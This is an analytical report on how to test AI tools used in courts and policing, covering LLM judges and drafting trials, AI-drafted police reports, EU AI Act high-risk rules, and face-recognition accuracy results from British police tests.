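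The second experiment used a more ordinary case, a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the case to GPT-5, which chose the legally correct state in every run. The 61 federal judges in the original study had done so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure from the legally correct choice as a mistake, because in half of the versions the law was a flexible standard, which leaves judges some discretion.

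Results like these are good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence about drafting in a working court. Both experiments supplied the facts, as an agreed statement or another judge's findings, while many ordinary cases depend on whom to believe. Some decisions also have no correct answer to test against. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared three models with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases and found that the models' sentences varied less than the judges', but it had to use the judges' average sentence as its benchmark.

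The war crimes experiment also shows why nobody can detect an influence on a judge by reading the judgment. Sympathy swayed the judges' decisions, but none mentioned it in their written reasons. A judge swayed by an AI draft could likewise give ordinary legal reasons. This is a realistic concern because an initial figure or proposal can pull a later decision towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring in judges.

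A party may also try to influence the draft through its submissions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether 20 model set-ups acting as judges can be swayed in this way. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) doubt that a human judge can catch everything, and test whether requiring a model to reason in established legal doctrine limits its bias.

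To learn how AI affects judges' work, researchers have to give it to some judges and not to others. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to Pakistani judgments and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third, of 182, received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about 10 for those who received the chatbot and the general course.

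Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had the training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate did not rise. This is encouraging, but it rests on one year of district-level data. A district's share of trained judges also depends partly on how many enrolled, which the researchers did not randomise. They did find that districts with more and fewer trained judges had looked similar beforehand.

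The evidence on quality is weaker. Appeals are a poor count of errors, because a losing party may lack the money to appeal or never notice the mistake. It will also take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the trial began. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for the trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who made the same comparisons blind agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0%. But the judges supplied the opinions as coursework and may have chosen their better ones. None of these measures shows how often a judge caught a mistake by JudgeGPT.

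*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial with law students, counted errors in the finished work, after the students had had a chance to correct them. They did six legal tasks with a retrieval tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or without AI. Both kinds of AI improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the retrieval tool had about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Students have less experience than judges but perhaps more time to check, so the result may not apply in a busy court.

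### Police reports and transcripts

Axon, an American maker of police body cameras, sells a tool that transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company and academic partners, describes the tool's safeguards. The draft contains gaps where the model needs more information, and the officer must edit every gap and sign the report before submitting it. Officers could still fill in the gaps without checking the sentences in between.

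Users told the company that the tool saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual writing time. But a randomised trial by Adams, Barter and colleagues (first published in 2024 and listed in *From Weapons to Events*, a 2026 paper on AI for policing) found that AI did not make officers write reports faster. A trial that measures writing time is better evidence than users' own estimates, especially when the seller collects them.

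In a double-blind study, Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports, each with one report written using the AI tool and one without it. On a five-point scale, the AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), but did not differ significantly in completeness, neutrality or objectivity. The two gains are uncertain because the study tested five qualities. A strict correction for multiple comparisons would require p-values below 0.01, and the p-values for these gains were 0.033 and 0.019.

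The study does not describe any comparison between the reports and the footage. An expert who reads only the report can judge whether it is coherent, but not whether it accurately records what the suspect said. Since the draft comes from audio alone, it can also match the transcript and still omit a push that nobody mentioned aloud.

There appear to be no trials of how accurate AI-drafted police reports are. An evaluator could run one by staging incidents with scripted actors, so that the facts are known in advance. Officers would write reports with and without the tool, and assessors who didn't know which reports used it would count the invented, missing and wrongly attributed facts.

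The usual measure for transcripts is the share of words that the software gets wrong, but some errors matter much more than others. Dropping the "not" from "I did not hit him" counts as one wrong word, yet it reverses the meaning. The measure can also miss a witness's sentence being attributed to the suspect, because every word can still be right. Kulkarni and colleagues describe such misattribution as a known problem when several people talk at once, so a test should score speaker identification separately and use recordings with traffic, radios and interruptions.

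### Testing a small-claims tool

Suppose a court that decides 5,000 small claims a year is considering a tool that drafts the decisions. Such a tool is high-risk under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The figures in this example are invented, but a court could run the tests.

The court can first test the tool on text alone. Staff change an irrelevant detail in each of 50 closed files, such as the claimant's name or occupation, and the result should stay the same. They then change a decisive detail, such as by adding a receipt that proves payment, and the result should change. A tool that always favours the claimant would pass the first check but fail the second. Each file needs several runs, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study in which some models gave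 inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with random variation set to zero.

The next step is a blind comparison with past decisions. The tool drafts decisions for 200 closed files, from which staff have removed the original decision and anything written after it. Unpublished files are best, because published ones may be in the model's training data. Staff put both versions into the same format. Without knowing which is which, two judges from another court choose the better version and mark serious errors. If they prefer the tool's draft in half of the cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. For some files, a judge other than the original one should also write a fresh decision, to show how often judges disagree.

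The court also needs to test whether its judges catch the tool's mistakes. Liu and colleagues inserted five kinds of false citation into extracts from real legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 82.8% of the errors overall but only 18.2% of wrong page references. Judging by its scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms. The court would test its judges in the same way. Twenty judges each review 30 drafts from closed files, so that no real litigant is at risk. They know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. Of the 600 drafts, 120 have one error each.

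| Planted error | Drafts | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum or date | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Case that does not exist | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| Real case that does not support the point | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Defendant's best argument left out | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 120 | 84 | 70% |

The court can now estimate how many errors would reach litigants:

errors that get through = decisions × share of drafts with a serious error × share of errors missed

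If the blind comparison found serious errors in 4% of drafts, judges would miss 5,000 × 0.04 × 0.30, or 60, a year. But the average catch rate applies only if the tool's real errors resemble the planted mix. If the tool usually leaves out an argument, judges miss 60% of its errors and 120 get through. The court should compare these figures with the serious errors that the assessors found in the old human decisions.

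Even 120 may be too low, because judges who know they are being tested, with an error in every fifth draft, are probably more alert than judges in ordinary work, where one draft in 25 has an error. The court could reduce this problem by planting fewer errors over a longer period, though it would then need more drafts. It should also record how often judges "corrected" something that was right, and how long each review took, since the tool saves no time if a careful review takes as long as writing the decision.

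A final test measures anchoring. The court picks files that either side could reasonably win and randomly gives each judge a draft for the claimant, an equally well-written draft for the defendant, or no draft. Suppose the claimant wins 70% of the time with a favourable draft, 55% with no draft and 40% with an unfavourable one. The drafts have changed the winner in a large share of close cases, even if every sentence in them is accurate. The court could then have judges note a provisional result before opening the draft, and repeat the test to see whether the gap shrinks.

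## Which systems the EU AI Act counts as high-risk and what proof it asks for

A court that buys a small-claims tool can design its own tests, but the AI Act also requires evidence from the tool's provider. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The court is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The Act requires this evidence only for high-risk systems, and the provider must supply most of it.

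In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties and rewrote a definition on which most infrastructure cases depend, but left the requirements themselves largely unchanged.

### Regulated products and listed uses

An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product, or because its use is on a list. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product route. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

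A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. A music recommender in a toy does not count, but a lift's door controller does, even if its maker only wanted an efficient lift, because a malfunction could injure someone.

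For some products, the Act defines which AI is high-risk but leaves the requirements to other laws. Trains, cars and aircraft were in this group from the start, and the 2026 amendment added machinery. A system that stops trains from colliding can therefore be high-risk, but the Act's technical requirements will apply to it only through railway law.

The other route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III. Four of its eight areas matter most here:

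- **Biometrics:** identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions.
- **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **Law enforcement:** assessing a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, judging the reliability of evidence, acting as a lie detector, and profiling people in investigations.
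- **Justice:** helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. A dangerous use that is not on the list does not count as high-risk by this route.

The system must also count as AI, which under the Act means that it infers from its input how to generate outputs. OxRec's fixed formula is a borderline case. Its developers derived the weights from data, but the finished formula only weights 13 answers and adds them up. If such a score counts as AI, it is clearly on the high-risk list.

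### Who decides what a system is for

Classification depends mainly on intended purpose, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, an automated passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo only verifies identity, so it is not a remote identification system. It becomes a remote identification system if it also searches a criminal database for that face.

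Under the draft guidelines, adding a human who confirms each output does not change a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. For example, the European Commission describes a tool for repetitive court cases that groups similar facts, finds past decisions and proposes text for the judgment. The grouping function might be exempt on its own, but the combined tool is high-risk.

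A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk when it goes on sale if its maker doesn't intend it for a high-risk use such as drafting judgments. If a court then uses it to draft judgments, Article 25 treats the court as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The maker must give the court documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. If the terms of use include that restriction, the court could have to prove the reliability of a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

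### Exemptions, and why profiling rules them out

A listed use can be exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3) if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, lists four kinds of task that qualify, and the Commission's drafts give examples of them.

| Exempt task | Example |
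|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking that a probation officer has completed every field of a risk form |
| Improving finished human work | Polishing the style of a judgment that a judge has written |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Collecting and sorting prior convictions for a case file |

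Small changes in function can end an exemption. Software that files visa documents under "travel itinerary" or "translations" performs a procedural task, but if it labels them as useful or less useful, it is assessing the application. A tool that lists the legal provisions on a benefit performs a preparatory task, but recommending that the benefit be granted goes beyond preparation.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must record its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. In 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, more than a hundred civil-society organisations called for the removal of this exemption, objecting that it lets a company decide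 whether strict rules apply to its own product. The written record answers part of that objection because authorities can check it, but they have to pick out the doubtful cases from all the others.

No exemption applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

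This rule follows from the reason for the exemptions, which is that exempt systems leave the substance of the decision to someone else. A profile is already a judgement about the person, so it affects the substance of the decision even if the software's task looks small. A reoffending score that falls under the Act is therefore always high-risk, even when a probation officer makes the final decision.

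### What police may not do

Article 5 bans some uses altogether. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts nine prohibited practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. Four of them bear most directly on police work:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from their personality traits;
- building or expanding face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
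- using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with three exceptions.

The exceptions to the last ban allow police to use the system to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must also permit the practice, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

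A camera van like the London Metropolitan Police's would have to meet all these conditions in the EU. This ban does not cover searching recorded footage for a face, but systems that do this are high-risk.

Most reoffending scores remain legal because of the word "solely" in the first ban. *Law Enforcement*, a set of draft examples from the European Commission, classes scores for detained young suspects, prisoners and people on probation as high-risk rather than prohibited, because verifiable facts already link these people to a crime. A score that used personality to predict who in the general population will commit crimes would lack such facts.

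The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not in police interrogations. A system that judges a suspect's credibility from tiny facial movements is therefore high-risk, and legal if it meets the Act's requirements. Its provider would have to state how accurate it is, which requires knowing which people in the test were lying.

### The hard cases

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission has published drafts for consultation, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a final version. The drafts classify seven systems as follows.

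| System | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reoffending score | Yes | It assesses a person, and profiling rules out an exemption |
| Tool that drafts judgments | Yes | It helps to interpret facts and apply the law |
| AI that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Map of likely crime locations | No | It makes predictions about places, not identifiable people |
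| Gunshot detector | No | It detects sounds, not people |
| Court transcription | No | It records speech without evaluating it |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Separate systems handle grid safety |

Most of these classifications depend on a particular function, so adding a feature can reverse them. A crime map becomes high-risk if it predicts which person will offend in the area. Court transcription software may become high-risk if it also selects the key arguments for the judge. A platform that analyses traffic but does not trigger any changes to the signals is not high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk.

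The hardest pair to tell apart are two anomaly detectors for electricity grids. The Service Desk classes one as high-risk but not the other, which warns a control centre of outages.

| | High-risk detector | Detector that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | Anomalies in data patterns while the grid is operating | Anomalies and signs of an impending outage |
| What it is for | Supporting decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Warning the control centre, so that an operator can take precautions such as switching loads |
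| The reason given | Its role in those critical functions | It is one precaution among several, is not essential to safe operation and does not act by itself |

Switching loads is a decision about load distribution, so both descriptions could fit the same product. The stated reasons don't distinguish the two either, because both detectors support a human operator and, under the Commission's general guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification.

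The Service Desk's point that a wrong warning would not cause an outage covers false positives but not false negatives. If operators rely on the detector and it misses a fault, they may lose the chance to prevent an outage.

Being one precaution among several is also a weak reason to exclude the outage detector. The Service Desk's guidance classes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, even though it compares the system to an emergency button and says that managing the bridge does not depend on it. The guidance includes the system because a failure could leave a potential collapse undetected. The same reasoning would bring in the outage detector, at least where an outage puts people in danger.

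The drafts also treat maintenance inconsistently. For regulated products, detecting worn parts is a safety function if neglecting them could hurt someone. For infrastructure, the Service Desk excludes predictive maintenance because it only helps prevent failures.

The July 2026 amendment may change some of these answers, because the Service Desk's examples use the older definition of a safety component. Under the new text, a part has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The text excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as improving performance, efficiency or convenience, which strengthens the case for leaving out demand forecasts. But under the new Article 6(1b), a system is a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even if the exclusion would otherwise apply.

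Under that test, whether the outage detector counts as high-risk depends on how it is used and what other safeguards exist. A missed warning may endanger nobody if independent equipment protects the grid whether or not the detector works. But if the operator has cut back other monitoring because the detector usually works, a missed warning could leave a hospital or a patient on a home ventilator without power. A provider cannot settle this by testing the detector alone, because it also needs to know what else would catch the fault and how often operators act on the warning.

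The Service Desk also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances. It acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but says there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm. Article 6(1b) does not contain the word "direct", so the final guidelines will have to explain whether that reasoning holds.

### Does the line follow potential harm?

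The EU AI Act's high-risk classification depends only partly on how much harm a system could cause. The Commission treats law enforcement strictly because police have far more power than the people they deal with, and a wrong output can lead to surveillance, arrest or detention. Within each area, however, classification depends on the function that the provider describes, and some systems that can make harmful errors are not classed as high-risk.

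The Commission accepts that an inaccurate court transcript may become part of the evidence and affect someone's fundamental rights. It still excludes transcription software from the high-risk class because the software's purpose is to record speech, not to help a judge interpret facts. Yet a missing "not" in a transcript can change how a judge interprets the facts more than a clumsy case summary does. The law-enforcement examples don't mention tools that draft police reports. By the Commission's reasoning, such a tool would probably be outside the high-risk class unless it also assessed the evidence.

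Crime maps have attracted the most criticism. Campaign groups such as Fair Trials and European Digital Rights wanted the Act to ban predictions about places as well as about people. They argue that crime records partly reflect where police have looked. If police send more patrols to a district because of a map, they record more offences there, and the next map shows an even higher risk. People who live there are stopped more often, even though the software doesn't name them.

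The gunshot detector raises a similar problem, because a false alarm can send officers to a street where they expect to find someone with a gun. People may get hurt even though the system analyses sounds and not people. Detectors of weapons, fighting stances and number plates are also outside the high-risk class, unless they identify or profile people. By contrast, a tool that drafts decisions on small unpaid bills is high-risk.

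The Commission's approach has advantages. A provider knows before the sale what its product is for, but often cannot know how each customer will use it. A rule that covered every system whose errors could hurt someone would cover almost all police software, including a program that schedules patrols. The narrower list also lets inspectors spend their time on fewer systems. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to systems that are not on the list.

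The critics nevertheless have the better argument on crime maps and gunshot detectors. Both are used to send police officers to people, and an error can do as much harm as one in many listed uses. The EU could add these two uses to the list without covering all police software. Until it does, a police force that buys a gunshot detector should ask for its false alarm rate, although the Act does not require the seller to measure it.

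### What the provider must show

Providers of high-risk systems must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which leave much to the provider's judgement.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Which metrics and thresholds, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
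| 10: Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | How representative is sufficient |
| 11: Documentation | Write down how the system meets the requirements | How strong the evidence must be |
| 12: Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Which events, except in remote biometric identification |
| 13: Instructions | Tell deployers what the system can do and where it may fail | How well deployers must understand it |
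| 14: Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | How many errors they must catch |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and declare the accuracy | What level is appropriate |

The provider first identifies the harm the system could do in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It then reduces the risks through design, adds safeguards against those it cannot remove, and informs or trains deployers about the rest. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life, using data from actual use. Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so a police force's choice of where to place its cameras is largely outside the provider's analysis.

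The Act requires testing before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, but does not prescribe a type of test. A provider may include a trial in real conditions under Article 60. It may also use conversational tests, but the metrics must suit the system's intended purpose.

Data must also suit the place where the system will be used and the people it will be used on. For a score like OxRec, which was first developed on Swedish data, this would mean showing that the data are suitable for Dutch clients. If developers did not train the system on data, the requirement applies only to the data they use for testing.

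To find out whether a face matcher makes more errors with one ethnic group, a tester may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The amended Act lets providers process such data if no other data will do, and requires them to restrict access and delete the data afterwards. It extends this permission to deployers, so a police force could run its own check, but it doesn't require the force to run one.

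Logs let others partly reconstruct what happened. For remote biometric identification, they must record when the system was in use, which database it searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. They need not record inputs that produced no match, so a complete log can contain no trace of a wanted person whom the system missed. Detecting such misses still requires a seeding test.

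Article 14 requires a design that lets people interpret outputs properly, resist the tendency to trust them too much, and intervene. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police if it would be disproportionate. These requirements concern what people are able to do, so a stop button in the design is not evidence that someone will intervene when needed at the end of a long shift.

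Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected input, for example with a backup. In systems that continue to learn, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become input for later outputs. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or altering an input slightly so that the system misreads it.

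### No pass mark

The Act does not say how accurate any system has to be. Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds", but does not say how many test cases the provider needs or how certain the result has to be. The provider of the hypothetical grid detector that caught nine of ten faults could set a threshold of 85% before the test and pass with a measured rate of 90%, although ten faults are too few to show that the true rate is above 85%.

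A single error threshold for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because the same error rate could be harmless in one and deadly in another. Even for one product, the right threshold depends on the base rate and the harm each kind of error causes. Article 8 also gives authorities some leverage by tying compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider would struggle to defend a 10% miss rate if comparable products miss 1%.

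Because the Act sets no minimum accuracy figure, the provider chooses the standard its own system has to meet. The best protection is the provider's duty to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Buyers can then compare products, but only if the companies calculate their error rates in the same way, which the two sides in the dispute over the London cameras did not. Buyers should ask for the threshold, the number of test cases, the base rate and the test conditions alongside any percentage.

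### Who checks the evidence

For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the provider checks the evidence before the system comes into use. Under Article 43(2), the providers of judgment-drafting tools, reoffending scores and grid detectors assess their own systems. They check their quality management system and technical documentation against the requirements, then sign a declaration that the system conforms. An authority can demand the documents later.

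For biometric systems, by contrast, a provider may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request, or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. The notified body can look at the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are inadequate. For systems intended for the police, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

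Outside checks are therefore more likely for a face matcher than for a score that influences how long someone stays in prison. This is partly because assessors have established methods for measuring face recognition and far fewer for evaluating systems that draft court judgments. But self-assessment works worst where methods are unsettled, because outsiders have no agreed test for challenging the provider's choice of method.

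Manufacturers of regulated products follow the assessment procedures in their products' own safety laws, but must also meet the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment clarifies that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. The manufacturer may rely on standards instead if product law allows this and it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

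### Missing standards and later deadlines

Harmonised standards could supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025.

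The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others were still under development. This standard cannot fill the gap on accuracy, because a company can have excellent procedures for recording test results and still sell a detector that misses half the faults. It also does not give providers of biometric systems the complete set of standards they need to assess themselves.

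The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the standards were delayed.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products |
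| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A police force that buys a face matcher in 2026 may therefore use it for more than three years before the provider has to produce the evidence required by Articles 9 to 15.

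A privately owned grid operator could go indefinitely without a system that meets the new requirements, because the European Union applies the deadline to the date when the first unit of a given type and model was sold. If a company sells one detector before the deadline and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling identical ones to private operators without ever meeting the requirements.

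## Face recognition at the settings police use

The EU AI Act leaves providers to choose their accuracy metrics, but face recognition testers already agree on the main ones. Their results can still differ. Two British tests examined software from the Israeli company Corsight at the same threshold. The National Physical Laboratory found that it recognised 89% of people on the watchlist, while researchers at Cambridge University found 50.7%. Essex Police, who used the software, had to decide which figure to act on.

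### The two identification rates

A pass is one walk through the area the cameras cover. The true positive identification rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that raise an alert for the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of passes by everyone else that raise an alert.

The laboratory ran its 2022 footage through Corsight's Apollo 4 software with a watchlist of about 180,000 images, then estimated the false positive rates for smaller lists.

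| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alerts | False positive rate, 180,000 images | 18,000 images | 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

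Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false positive rate. Raising it from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false alerts but lowered the recognition rate by about 11 percentage points.

Watchlist size matters because the software compares each face with every image on the list. If each comparison has a chance *q* of producing a false match, a list of *N* images gives:

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, or about *N* × *q* when the result is small

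At threshold 55, *q* is about 1 in 100 million, so a list one tenth as long gives about one tenth as many false alerts. The shorter list barely changes the recognition rate, because the right image usually gets the highest score even on the longer list.

The rates for the shorter lists depend on an imprecise measurement. The seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from only three of the 401 volunteers, and the standard error (0.13%) is almost as large as the rate (0.17%).

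Street conditions also affect the recognition rate. At threshold 55, it ranged from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% on another day at Piccadilly Circus. This difference is larger than chance would explain, even though every filming day was sunny.

The recognition rate showed no clear relation to crowding over the five days, although crowding should lower it because people block the camera's view of one another. In Cardiff, with about 1,600 passers-by an hour, the rate was 91.2%. In Oxford Street it was 91.0% on a day with about 4,400 an hour and 85.4% on a day with about 4,800. The laboratory had asked its volunteers not to bunch together, so the software may perform worse in a dense crowd than these figures suggest.

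A claim such as "98% accurate" means nothing by itself when so many factors affect the results, as Essex Police's account of its testing, *Live Facial Recognition*, also points out. With 1,800 images at threshold 55, the laboratory's results could be reported as 89% accuracy, the share of watchlist members recognised, or as 99.998%, the share of other passers-by correctly ignored. On its website, Essex Police equates a false-alert chance of less than 0.2% with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500.

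### What Essex knew when it started

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024. Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, lists the evidence the force had at the time. Much of it came from the supplier, which passed on results attributed to two US government tests in 2022.

One set of results came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from many companies and publishes the results. According to the supplier, the software falsely matched 0.11% of pairs of different people when both were Black women, 0.10% when both were white men, 0.07% for Black men and 0.05% for white women. The supplier subtracted the lowest rate from the highest and presented the difference, 0.06 percentage points, as the smallest of any algorithm tested. But on the same figures, Black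 women were 2.2 times as likely as white women to be falsely matched. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the company's accuracy figures or its claim to have the least biased algorithm.

Even if the figures were right, they would be of little use for judging live cameras on a high street. They are rates per comparison, at a setting where one in 1,000 comparisons between different white men gives a false match. At that rate, a passer-by checked against 2,000 images would have an 86% chance of triggering a false alert. Live cameras need a setting about 100,000 times stricter, and the algorithm that treats groups most evenly at a lenient setting may not do so at a strict one.

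A laboratory ranking also leaves out the local cameras and lighting, the age of the watchlist photographs, and what officers do after an alert. Corsight's software identified 99.8% of people in the other US test, which the Department of Homeland Security ran in busy simulated conditions, but only about half in the Cambridge test on an Essex street.

Two other British forces, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, had already recognised this problem. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm, made by NEC, performed well, but still commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it in operational conditions. Computer Weekly reports that at the recommended threshold it gave one false match in 6,000 passes with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and one in 60,000 with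 a watchlist of 1,000. At lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than Asian or white people triggered false alerts.

Those thresholds apply only to NEC's software, because each company has its own scoring scale. Essex's earlier impact assessment nevertheless said the force would set its threshold at "0.6 or above", a figure from the NEC test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

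The force also ran its own two-day test in July 2024, with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It found no false positives at threshold 45 and then chose the more cautious 55. Finding no false positives was weak evidence because, at the rate the laboratory later estimated for threshold 45 and 1,800 images, the system would produce only one false alert in about 8,300 passes on average.

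The first false alert in use came on 19 October 2024 in Southend, where the cameras scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people. Jennings traces it to a low-resolution thumbnail on the watchlist. The force then replayed the footage at threshold 40 and got alerts for the same five people, including the false match, and for four more. Those four appeared to be on the watchlist, but a visual check was inconclusive. If they were, the live system had found four watchlist members and missed at least four.

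### 89% or 50.7%

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University used paid actors in a larger check for the force. Their report, published in March 2026, also covers who appears on watchlists and whether deployments affect crime. The force also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test, on the Home Office's recommendation.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
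| Subjects | 401 people from extras agencies and the police cadets | 188 actors |
| Place and date | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Method | Software run later on recorded footage | Walks past police vans during a live deployment |
| Denominator | 3,988 logged passes, averaged by person | Watchlist members known to be present |
| Recognised at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |

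Chance cannot explain a gap of almost 39 points. Even if each actor counted only once, the margin of error on the Cambridge figure would be about 7 points either way. Watchlist size hardly affects recognition, so it can't explain the gap either.

The denominators differ, but counting people rather than passes would normally narrow the gap. If an actor walked past several times and a single alert counted as recognition, the rate per person would be at least as high as the rate per pass. Excluding passes in which the software detected no face would raise a recognition rate, but the laboratory used its barcode log to add those passes back.

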